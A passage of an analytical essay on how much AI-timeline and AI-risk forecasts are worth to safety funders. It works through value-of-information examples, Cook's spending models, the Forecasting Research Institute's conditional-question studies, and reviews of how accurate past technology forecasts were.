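In the term before the minus sign, the decision-maker learns the state and then picks the best action for it, while in the term after it, they must pick one action without knowing the state. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when the same action is best in every state.

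Forecasts of AI fall short of perfect information in two ways. A perfect date would still leave a funder unsure whether the AI will be dangerous, and real forecasts of the date are sometimes wrong. The formula needs only a small change to allow for both. If *f* is whatever the funder learns, then

value of learning *f* = E<sub>*f*</sub>[max<sub>*a*</sub> E(*V*(*a*, *s*) | *f*)] − max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*V*(*a*, *s*)].

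The funder now picks the action that is best on average given *f*. Paying for a forecast makes sense if it is worth more than it costs.

### A fast programme and a slow one

Suppose a foundation has $10 million and three ways to spend it (the numbers in this example are invented). The first is to fund a fast programme that studies today's AI models. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that such work is more likely to be relevant if transformative AI arrives soon, but to keep the arithmetic simple, the programme in this example does the same amount of good whenever it arrives.

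The foundation could instead fund a slow programme that trains new researchers and works on basic concepts. Byrnes's *“Endgame safety” for AGI* explains why money can't always speed up this kind of work. Ten times as many people won't solve a conceptual problem ten times faster. Refining a counterintuitive argument and persuading a whole field of it takes years, as does building and testing complicated tools. If AI arrives early, the slow programme achieves nothing.

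The foundation's last option is to spend the money on something unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets.

| | AI arrives early | AI arrives late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast programme | 4 | 4 |
| Slow programme | 0 | 10 |
| Other uses | 3 | 3 |

The two AI programmes produce these values only if the danger from AI is real. If it isn't, they produce nothing.

Suppose a foundation is certain of the danger and thinks AI is equally likely to arrive early or late. It would choose the slow programme, which is worth 5 on average, compared with 4 and 3 for the other options. With a perfect forecast of when AI will arrive, it would choose the fast programme for an early arrival and the slow one for a late arrival. That would be worth (4 + 10)/2 = 7 on average, so the forecast is worth 7 − 5 = 2.

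Now suppose the forecaster is right 70% of the time. When the forecast is "late", the slow programme is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. When it is "early", the slow programme is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the foundation switches to the fast one and gets 4. The average is 5.5, a gain of 0.5. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time adds nothing, because after a forecast of "early" the slow programme is worth 4, the same as the fast one. Above 60%, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.05.

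The 60% forecaster would have a Brier score of 0.48, slightly better than the 0.50 of someone who always said 50%. So a forecaster can have some skill and still be no help in deciding on a particular grant.

If $10 million spent on other uses does 3 units of good, each unit costs about $3.3 million, so the foundation should pay up to about $1.7 million for the 70% forecast and $6.7 million for perfect timing.

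The gain also depends on how close the choice was before the forecast. A perfect forecast is worth most, 2.4, to a foundation that puts the chance of early arrival at 60%, where the two programmes look equally good. A foundation that puts the chance at 90% already favours the fast programme, so a perfect forecast would be worth only 0.6.

### When the danger is also in doubt

Most foundations aren't certain that AI is dangerous. If the chance that it is dangerous is 20%, the slow programme is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 and the fast one 0.8, so the foundation spends its money on other uses and gets 3. A perfect date is then worth nothing, because even if the foundation learns that AI will arrive late, the slow programme is worth only 2, which is still less than the 3 it gets from other uses.

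An untimed argument can be worth more than a better date. Suppose the foundation puts the probability of danger at 20% and commissions a careful study of whether training gives AI systems the goals their developers intend. There is a 20% chance that the study raises the foundation's probability of danger to 80%, and an 80% chance that it lowers it to 5%. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their chances, is the 20% the foundation started with, because a foundation that expected the study to make it more worried should be more worried already.

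If the probability rises to 80%, the slow programme is worth 4 and the foundation switches to it, gaining 1. Otherwise it carries on as before. The argument is therefore worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

If the foundation has both the argument and a perfect date, and the probability rises to 80%, it gets 3.2 from the fast programme when AI arrives early and 8 from the slow one when it arrives late. That averages 5.6, a gain of 2.6 over the other uses. The argument has a 20% chance of succeeding, so the two together are worth 0.2 × 2.6, or 0.52. The date is worth nothing alone, but it adds 0.32 for a foundation that will have the argument.

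### When the date is worth more than the argument

The result depends heavily on how the foundation would otherwise use its money. The next table changes only the value of those other uses, so the chance of danger is still 20%.

| Value of other uses | Argument alone | Perfect date alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

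The last row describes a foundation whose rules allow it to fund only AI safety. It would fund one of the two programmes however likely the danger was, so an argument that the danger is real can't change its choice, but a better date can. A general foundation deciding whether to enter the field should therefore care more about such arguments, while a specialist foundation should care more about dates. This may partly explain why people who work on AI safety argue about timelines so much, while outsiders often want to know why they should worry at all.

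The date also becomes valuable to a general foundation that is already fairly worried about AI. If the foundation's other uses for the money are worth 3, a perfect date starts to matter once the chance of danger passes 30%, because the slow programme is then worth more than 3 if AI arrives late. The date is worth 0.5 when the chance of danger is 40%, and 1.5 when it is 60%.

Sometimes neither the argument nor the date is worth anything alone, but the two together are. Suppose the study is less persuasive, with a one-in-three chance of raising the probability of danger to 50% and otherwise lowering it to 5%. Even at 50%, the slow programme is worth only 2.5, so the argument alone doesn't change the foundation's decision. But if the foundation also learned that AI would arrive late, the slow programme would be worth 5. Together, the argument and the date are worth 0.33.

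The example also assumes that early and late arrival are equally dangerous. Greenblatt thinks the risk is higher if AI comes soon. Suppose the chance of danger is 60% if AI arrives early and 20% if it arrives late, for an average of 40%. A perfect date is then worth 0 instead of 0.5, because the slow programme has time to work only if AI arrives late, when it probably isn't needed.

The value of the untimed argument also depends partly on a forecast. The gain of 0.2 assumes that the foundation thinks early and late arrival are equally likely. A foundation that put the chance of early arrival at 90% would gain only 0.04 from the same argument, because its best response would be to fund the fast programme, which is barely better than the other uses. One that put the chance of late arrival at 90% would gain 0.84. The same argument can therefore be worth about twenty times as much to one funder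 as to another, solely because they disagree about dates.

### Cook's models of how fast to spend

Funders more often have to decide how much to spend each year than choose between two programmes, which they rarely do. Tristan Cook has estimated what accurate dates are worth for the yearly spending decision.

The estimate builds on a model from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022). In the model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder can spend on research, which increases the ability to make AGI safe, or on influence over the people developing it. Any money left over earns a return. Spending more in one year brings diminishing returns, research can go out of date, and influence becomes more expensive as competitors arrive. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. As preparedness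 increases, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest chance of success, averaged over the years in which AGI might arrive.

Almost every input to Cook and Corlouer's model is a guess. They assumed a budget of $4 billion that would grow by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% a year after a decade. They discounted the future by 2% a year to allow for other catastrophes. In their medium case, the world would have a 10% chance of success if AGI arrived immediately. They urged readers to try their own numbers and published a tool for doing so.

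With a 2030 median for AGI and medium difficulty, the best schedule was to spend an average of about 30% of the money each year until 2030. With a 2040 median it was about 12%, and with a 2050 median about 10%. Cook and Corlouer thought funders were spending at most 3%. On these figures, funders should spend more under all three medians, and the date affects only how much more.

A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook 2022), compared two distributions for when AI arrives. The "short" one had a median of 2027, and the "medium" one, from the forecasting site Metaculus, had a median of 2039. Cook worked out the best spending schedule for each, then how well each schedule would do if the other distribution was right. He repeated this with a second model, in which the funder builds up skills and staff instead of money and chooses when to stop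 building and put everyone to work on the problem. The table gives the chance of success, adjusted for the discount rate, in the medium-difficulty case.

| | Money model | Skills and staff model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short is right, funder planned for medium | 17.8% | 11.3% |
| Short is right, funder planned for short | 21.3% | 13.4% |
| *Gain from correcting the error* | *20%* | *19%* |
| Medium is right, funder planned for short | 12.7% | 14.8% |
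| Medium is right, funder planned for medium | 17.2% | 21.7% |
| *Gain from correcting the error* | *35%* | *47%* |

Cook gives the gains in the skills and staff model as 18% and 45%, probably because he rounded differently.

Cook's summary and his analysis contradict each other about which error is worse. According to the summary, a funder gains 40% by moving from near certainty in medium timelines to short ones, and 20% by moving the other way. The table shows the opposite, and so does his discussion, where he writes that the gains are greatest for someone who is very confident in short timelines. The summary seems to have swapped the two directions. In these models, then, a funder loses more by being wrongly sure that AI is close than by being wrongly sure that it is further off.

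This makes sense because a funder who wrongly expects AI soon spends heavily and can't get the money back. A funder who wrongly expects a long wait still has most of the money and can spend some of it quickly once the mistake becomes clear. The difference between the two mistakes is larger in the skills and staff model because saving brings higher returns there, so spending too early costs more.

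Changing the estimated probability of short timelines by less than ten percentage points brought little or no gain, and even a move from 40% to 60% brought very little. When a spending schedule is already close to the best one, moderate adjustments hardly change the result. A funder who adjusts the budget slightly after every new forecast is probably wasting effort.

The gains of 20% to 47% also overstate what a typical funder should expect from better forecasts, because they assume that the funder is certain and wrong. Suppose a funder instead thinks the two distributions are equally likely. If they learned which was right and planned accordingly, their average chance of success in the money model would be (21.3% + 17.2%)/2 = 19.25%. Without learning it, they could follow the medium schedule and average (17.8% + 17.2%)/2 = 17.5%. Learning which distribution is right therefore increases the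 chance of success by at most 10%, and the actual gain is smaller because a compromise between the two schedules would do better than either one. In the skills and staff model, the limit is about 6%. Knowing the exact year would be worth more, but no forecaster can provide it.

A confident funder has even less reason to check. Someone 95% sure of short timelines expects learning the truth to raise the chance of success by only about 1%. Yet if they are wrong, they lose more than anyone else. People who doubt such a funder's judgement may therefore value a good forecast much more than the funder does.

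Other inputs mattered as much as the date in the 2022 model. Having 50% more money raised the chance of success by about 22%, and having 50% less lowered it by about 31%. A "fire alarm" that let funders spend 10% of their money in the final six months raised the chance of success by 36%, which is similar to the gain from correcting a confident error about dates. Yudkowsky, however, doubts that any such alarm will come.

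The uncertainty about money was justified. Cook and Corlouer published their model on 24 October 2022 and named the FTX Foundation as one of the two main funders. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, went bankrupt less than three weeks later.

There are good reasons to distrust the model. Cook and Corlouer say it handles other people's research poorly and keeps diminishing returns constant over time. In the comments on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, one reader noticed that the all-out effort in the skills and staff model began after the most likely date for AGI. The reader found this very counterintuitive and wondered if it was a reason to reject the model.

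*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a rival model that gives much lower spending rates than Cook and Corlouer's, at or below 5% a year even if AI arrives early. The funder in this model chooses a rate once per decade and values any money left after AGI, which is a reason to save that Cook and Corlouer's funder doesn't have. The choice between these models can affect a budget more than a ten-year change in the forecast.

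Cook's timelines are also out of date. The short distribution gave a 25% chance of AGI before the end of 2025, but AGI did not arrive by then, and the distribution's median is now only a year away. Today's forecasters, such as Kokotajlo and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, still disagree at least as widely. A funder could rerun the model with their figures, but the lesson about confident errors will probably hold up better than the exact percentages.

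### Which events would change forecasters' minds

A funder can also ask which future events would be most informative about the danger from AI, rather than when AI will arrive. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such events. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change the interviewee's estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, and offered $1,000 to anyone whose idea led to one of the best questions.

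The answers were often vague worries. One expert imagined a "warning shot" in which AI left many people "locked out of control of their own destiny" in some important area of administration, and the response was inadequate. The institute's staff turned this into a question with a 2030 deadline and measurable conditions, but left out the inadequate response. The question resolves "yes" if, for example, AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year, or prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a democracy from taking part in a national election. The interviews produced 75 questions in all.

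The institute then measured how much each question would tell a forecaster. Let *U* be extinction from AI by 2100, and *c* the event in the question. The forecaster gives *P*(*U*), *P*(*c*) and *P*(*U*|*c*), the probability of extinction if the event happens. These determine *P*(*U*|not *c*). The score is

*P*(*c*) × *D*[*P*(*U*|*c*), *P*(*U*)] + *P*(not *c*) × *D*[*P*(*U*|not *c*), *P*(*U*)],

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. McCaslin and colleagues divide the result by the score of an imaginary question that would settle *U* completely. A score of 5% means that the forecaster expects the answer to remove 5% of their uncertainty about extinction.

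Eight superforecasters scored the leading questions, along with popular AI questions from the sites Metaculus and Manifold. All eight thought extinction from AI unlikely, giving it a probability of 0.25% on average. Eleven experts, whose average was about 17%, each scored a few of the questions.

| Event | Deadline | Sceptical superforecasters | Worried experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response fails to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
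| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel or other basic services | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No AGI exists that is both highly capable and apparently safe | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Forecasting sites are full of arrival questions like the one about machines matching humans. The superforecasters thought the event about as likely as not, but on average it hardly affected their estimate of extinction, so the answer would teach them almost nothing about that risk. The same question was about thirty times as informative to the worried experts. Someone who thinks powerful AI is probably safe has little reason to be alarmed when it arrives. In the foundation example, too, a perfect date was worth nothing to a funder who doubted the danger and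 a good deal to one who was sure of it.

The sceptics learned most from questions about actual harm. An event in which AI killed over a million people would raise their estimates of extinction risk about 23-fold on average, although they gave such an event only a 6% chance. Among questions with 2030 deadlines, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones from forecasting sites, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.025). The comparison is a little unfair to the sites, whose users mostly pick questions that interest them and aren't trying to learn about extinction.

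### How far to trust the scores

With so few forecasters, one person could decide a question's rank. Most of the 3.55% for the question about basic services came from a single superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of this person's estimated extinction risk therefore came from cases where the event happened, and the formula gives the question a score of 25% for this forecaster. The other seven superforecasters' scores averaged about 0.5%. One forecaster's strong opinion also accounts for much of the 6.34% at the top of the table.

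After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two individual questions. The top question had failed an earlier round, in which superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The institute brought it back for a supplementary survey. The finding that the interviews produced better questions is therefore much more reliable than the ranking of individual questions.

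The superforecasters' starting estimates weren't stable either. When seven of them answered a further survey in early 2024, their average probability of extinction was 0.94%, nearly four times the earlier figure. The whole increase came from two people, one who moved from 0.1% to 0.4% and another who moved from 1% to 4.2%. None of the events in the top questions had happened, so either news in the meantime or thinking about the scenarios had moved these two more than most of the events would have moved a typical superforecaster.

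For a funder, the larger problem is that the score measures changes in belief, whereas the formula from health economics measures improvements in decisions. If the experts on a panel of judges said that AI had killed a million people and that cheap, extinction-level pathogens were feasible, the superforecasters would raise their average forecast from 0.94% to 6.21%. But the foundation in the example doesn't move its money from other uses to AI safety until the danger reaches 60%, or 30% if it knows AI will arrive late. The information would therefore be worth nothing to that foundation, though it would be very valuable to a funder whose threshold was 3%.

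The score also doesn't account for when the answer comes. The worried experts found questions about 2050 and 2070 (average score 5.9%) far more informative than questions about 2030 (0.6%). But a funder choosing between programmes this year can't wait until 2070 to find out whether anyone has built a safe AGI.

Even so, the study shows how untimed claims can become useful to forecasters. The best questions had dates and exact conditions, but their subjects came from experts describing in ordinary language how things might go wrong. Forecasting sites had produced hundreds of dated questions without covering many of these worries. A member of the institute's staff judged that existing questions mostly or completely captured only two of 31 expert ideas about whether AI systems would do what people want. The method takes a lot of work, though. It required more than 20 interviews and a team of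 question writers, and the institute suggests that language models could do some of the work.

### Why sceptics and worried experts still disagree

The eight superforecasters had already spent a long time arguing with people who were worried about AI, in another of the institute's projects. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger and asked them to work out why. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Matthews (2024) reported in Vox that "catastrophe" covered both extinction and a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or almost no economy, for at least a million years.

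The participants looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring the two sides closer together. They expected one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. Neither side moved much during the project, a result that Rosenberg and his colleagues later examined in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). A funder who hopes the next few years will settle the argument should therefore expect to make most grants while it continues.

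The two sides disagreed about what would count as evidence. McCaslin and colleagues report that in both projects, sceptics tended to value questions about concrete harm, while worried participants were more interested in advanced capabilities and whether developers could make AI do what people want. The sceptics tended to see controlling AI as a technical problem much like others that engineers have solved, and expected workable solutions to appear when they were needed. They would therefore be less alarmed by a new capability than someone who thinks the problem may be too hard to solve in time, and who would take the capability as a sign that time is running out.

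The groups agreed more when the institute gave them a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Some of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous may therefore be about when it would cause harm. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, most of the disagreement remained after both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. The thousand-year question also counted harms much milder than extinction, so the answers don't show how much of the agreement came from the longer period.

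## Whether past technology forecasts were better on what than on when

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that inventions are easier to predict than their dates, old forecasts should be more accurate about what was coming than about when. Researchers have checked several collections of forecasts whose deadlines have passed. Forecasters got the event right more often than the date, but they also predicted a great many things that never happened.

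### 435 forecasts from 16 documents

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked old forecasts on behalf of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to trust such documents when choosing causes to fund. Open Philanthropy picked documents from 1964 to 2000 that looked at least ten years ahead, including United Nations population projections and NASA's plans for space technology. Mullins's team extracted 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents and determined the outcomes of 435 of them.

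Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event missed the target date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts, or 35%, succeeded. The study's tables add up to 248 forecasts, or 57%, that came true by 2018, whether or not they met this rule.

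| Method | Forecasts | On time | True at any date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | 68% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | 70% |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 59% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% | 52% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 36% |
| All forecasts, including 15 by other methods | 435 | 35% | 57% |

Therefore, 57% of the forecasts named something that happened, and 61% of those (152 out of 248) got the date roughly right. On these figures, predicting the date was no harder than predicting the event. Of the 283 forecasts that failed, 96 came true at the wrong time and 187 hadn't come true. Some of those 187 may still come true, but others can't, such as a forecast that a country's economy would grow at a certain rate until 2000.

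Expert opinion did worst at predicting both what would happen and when, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so the result may reflect that report more than experts in general.

Forecasts of events that did happen were off by about six years on average, or seven including twelve extreme cases that Mullins left out of the statistical tests. Forecasts from quantitative trends were off by about five years and expert forecasts by about ten. In five of the twelve extreme cases, the event had happened before the forecast. The RAND report made a similar mistake when it predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had appeared in 1942.

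Mullins found that, among forecast events that happened, the event was about as likely to come before the forecast date as after it. This leaves out events that hadn't happened yet. Something forecast for 2000 that still hadn't happened by 2018 will be at least 18 years late if it ever happens. Counting such cases would make the forecasts look too optimistic about how soon things would arrive.

Accuracy also didn't fall with distance. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts and 36% for those of more than 20 years. But the 30% rule allows a 30-year forecast a 19-year window in which to come true, and a ten-year forecast only seven years. According to *Long range subjective probability* (2016), accuracy did fall with distance in Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, whose questions had fixed deadlines.

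### Whether 35% is better than guessing

Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time. The estimate assumes that an event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. With a horizon of *t* years, the target is 1 + 0.6*t* years wide, so the chance of hitting it by luck is

(1 + 0.6*t*)/59.

This averages about 21% over horizons from 1 to 36 years, but the study had no horizons below ten years, and leaving those out raises the average to 25%. For a 33-year forecast, the success rate expected from luck is 35%. One of the 16 documents, a 1967 book about the year 2000, made 32 forecasts 33 years ahead, and 12 of them (38%) succeeded, hardly better than luck.

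The estimate is also unfair to the forecasters because it assumes that every event happens at some point in the 59 years. It is fairer to compare it with the forecasts that came true, 61% of which were on time. This suggests real skill at timing, although many of the forecasts concerned slow-moving quantities such as population, which are easier to date than inventions. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, was not convinced by its estimate of how well guessing would do. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) concludes that it is hard to learn much from old forecasting exercises of any kind.

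### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The 1967 book was *The Year 2000*, by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. It lists 100 innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of experts rate them. The eight panellists used a five-point scale with "not yet" in the middle and "just wrong" below it, according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. About 45% of the innovations had an average rating high enough to count as accurate.

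The panel's scale separates mistakes about when from mistakes about what, but the 45% figure doesn't, because the other 55% includes both innovations that were merely late and ones that may never arrive. The panel gave some of its best ratings to the widespread use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of its worst to human hibernation.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a far better result. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation succeeding by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser thinks they expected 90% to 95% of the list to come true, though he also considers a milder reading in which "great likelihood" meant something like 65% to 90%. His evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they offered even odds, give or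 take a factor of five. Those odds allow probabilities as high as 83%, so the probabilities for the first list must have been higher.

If Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation a 92.5% chance and 45% came true, their average Brier score was about 0.95, worse than the 0.50 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. They correctly named many innovations that were coming, but a government that trusted their confidence would have done worse than one that gave each innovation a 50% chance.

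Albright also found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. This is probably because computers were already becoming cheaper and more powerful at a steady rate in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow that they lacked for subjects such as human hibernation.

### Military technology in 2020

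The most favourable results come from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 predictions about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior army scientists scored the predictions from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, and the average was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, communications and other information technology again did better, averaging 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles.

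Kott and Perconti then asked the easier question of whether each prediction pointed to a field where researchers had made significant progress and were still investing. They judged that 72 of the 81 (89%) did. This is the closest any of these studies comes to scoring "what" without "when", and it may be the more useful figure for someone choosing long-term research. But armies can pay for research on a weapon for decades without getting one that works, so continued spending is weak evidence that a prediction was right. Kott and Perconti were also judging the kind of research their own laboratory did.

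Kott and Perconti's 0.76 is far above the 14% that Fye and colleagues found in 2013 for technology forecasts more than ten years ahead. Much of the gap comes from how the studies scored forecasts. Fye and colleagues used the 30% rule, under which a forecast could fail because the event came too early or too late. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to 2020, and counted a technology as available once a finished system had passed its tests in any country, even if no army had adopted it. The choice of forecasts matters too. Mullins, a co-author of the 2013 study, used the same 30% rule in the 2018 study and found a success rate of 37% for technology forecasts.

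Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' hedges. If a forecaster wrote that a technology might be ready by 2020 provided research went well, they changed this to say it would be ready by then. The change makes scoring easier, but it treats careful forecasters too harshly when the technology doesn't arrive and gives them too much credit when it does.

### Science-fiction writers and futurists

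Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. A common objection is that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. Karnofsky tested this by hiring a research firm, Arb Research, to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, as he describes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions.

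Arb's researchers searched about a third of the three men's non-fiction. The table shows the men's scores for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The percentages leave out ambiguous cases, and "difficult" predictions are those that went well beyond what people expected at the time.

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Success rate | Success rate on difficult predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
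| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also thought ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, sums up Arb's results by saying the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

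Most of these predictions had no clear date, so Arb gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated ones. The scores therefore mainly measure whether the predictions were right about what would happen. Fewer than half of the clear cases came true, even with decades to do so. Only 18 clear cases were difficult technology predictions with a definite date. Eleven of those were right, but 18 is too few to show whether dated predictions did better.

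Karnofsky thinks this record is good enough to justify paying a lot of attention to forecasts of transformative AI. If such a forecast is only as reliable as Asimov's harder predictions, it still has roughly an even chance of being right, which he considers high enough for something so important. He also expects modern AI forecasts to be better than Asimov's, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them and practised giving accurate probabilities.

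The first argument is a reasonable reply to people who think the future is completely unknowable. But a writer's success rate isn't the probability that a particular new prediction is true, since it depends on which other predictions the writer made. The second argument has less support in the old record. Kahn and Wiener drew on five years of work by a research institute, and about 45% of their predictions were right, which is close to the rate for Asimov's magazine articles. Kahn and Wiener's predictions may have been harder, though, and nobody has compared the difficulty of the two sets.

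A blogger who went through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists scored them much more harshly. Among those who had made enough checkable predictions, the best was right about 10% of the time. The blogger gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% on a list of predictions for which an admirer had given him 86%. The blogger thought that most of these futurists had applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood. People who knew a subject well and learned from their mistakes did much better, but the blogger had picked them from memory, so they were probably people known for being right.

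Karnofsky cites two other reviews of Kurzweil, both covering predictions he made in 1999. About half of the predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true. For 2019, the false and weakly false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Kurzweil relied heavily on trends in computing, the field in which Kahn and Wiener had done best. Evidently, a forecaster can start from a good trend and still go wrong by assuming that it will keep accelerating and spread to everything else.

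These disagreements are partly about whom to study and partly about how generously to score. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model repeat part of Arb's work on a single article by Asimov. Of the ten predictions that both the model and Arb's researchers scored, they gave seven the same score. If scorers can differ that often, the gap between Asimov's 44% and Heinlein's 32% may not mean much.

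### The advantage of having no deadline

An undated prediction is easier to get right than a dated one, whatever the forecaster knows. Suppose someone lists inventions at random, each with a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, and predicts that all of them will arrive in 20 years. 22% of the predictions will count as successful under Mullins's rule. If the checkers ignore the date, they will find that 78% have come true after 50 years and 95% after a century. This person would seem far better at predicting what will be invented than when, despite having no special insight into either.

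The rise from 35% to 57% in Mullins's study is therefore not evidence that the forecasters understood events better than dates. A fairer test would include events the forecaster said would not happen. Kott and Perconti describe one such study. In 1981, researchers listed 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not. They were right about 13. Coin tosses would get at least 13 right only about 5% of the time, so this is modest evidence that the researchers could foresee what would happen, though it comes from a small study in one field.

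Vague wording also makes a prediction more likely to come true eventually. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that a central store of data "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made this true, but the decade in which it did so depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

None of these studies counts the inventions that forecasters missed. A forecaster who made ten correct predictions but missed the hundred most important inventions would get a perfect score. Kott and Perconti consider such omissions as serious as false predictions, since a country that fails to foresee an important weapon may face it in an enemy's hands. Omissions are just as serious for a funder of safety work, who may prepare for the wrong danger as a result.

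### From inventions to harms

In *Futurism's Track Record*, a post based on many old predictions and histories of invention, Muehlhauser wrote that futurists had been much better than other educated people of their time at judging what would be technically possible, but were often too optimistic about dates. He also thought that they, like everyone else, had shown little ability to foresee a technology's long-term social effects or which products people would buy.

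He offered these as impressions and wished that someone would do a systematic survey. He also relied partly on opinion to judge feasibility. If it was still unsettled whether a technology was possible, he looked at which way informed opinion was moving. By that standard, the few who expected AGI in 1955 already looked right when he wrote, because more experts had come to agree with them. This is a sensible stopgap, but growing agreement can't show that those few were right.

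If Muehlhauser's impression is correct, the record of past forecasts offers the least support for claims about a technology's consequences. The warning that superintelligence will kill everyone is such a claim, and it needs that support more than the claim that someone will build superintelligence, which is about feasibility. A reader of the post gave the example of airships, which people imagined long before anyone could build one. Almost all of them were wrong about how airships would be used and how they would change the world. Extinction may be easier to foresee than most social effects if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it depends on the AI's abilities and goals and hardly at all on how people choose to use the AI.

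A forecast can also fail because people reject a technology that works. Kahn and Wiener's forecast that engineers would use nuclear explosives for digging and mining was among the four the panel rated worst. The United States had already tested the idea in 1962 by blasting a huge crater in Nevada, but fallout and public opposition helped to end the programme.

The scoring rules excluded most claims that resemble warnings about AI. Mullins left out statements that something "may" or "could" happen, that it would happen "in the future", or that one thing would cause another. Mullins allowed forecasts that something would happen "soon", taking the word to mean within one to five years. Kott and Perconti left out a 1992 report that they considered insightful and prescient, because it gave no clear date. The record can't show whether untimed claims do worse than dated ones, because researchers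 removed the untimed claims before scoring.

Another difference is that many people try to make an invention work, whereas people try to prevent a harm. One success is usually enough for an invention, so the chance that it exists grows with every year of effort. The yearly chance of a harm falls if people get better at preventing it. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and that never changes, it is 63% likely within a century and almost certain eventually. If precautions halve the yearly chance every ten years, the total risk over all time is only about 18%. Someone who says that a disaster will happen "eventually" is therefore also predicting that precautions won't improve fast enough to prevent it.

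## How dated forecasts of AI progress have done

Forecasters have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 such predictions. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Human-level AI seemed to be about a generation away for decades, until the expected wait began to shrink in the 2020s.

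### An unsteady countdown

Since 2020, users of the forecasting site Metaculus have been predicting when someone will announce the first general AI system. To count, a system must be able to do several very different things, including passing a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car.

| When people forecast | Median date | Expected wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2049 | 28 years |
| 2022 | 2037 | 15 years |
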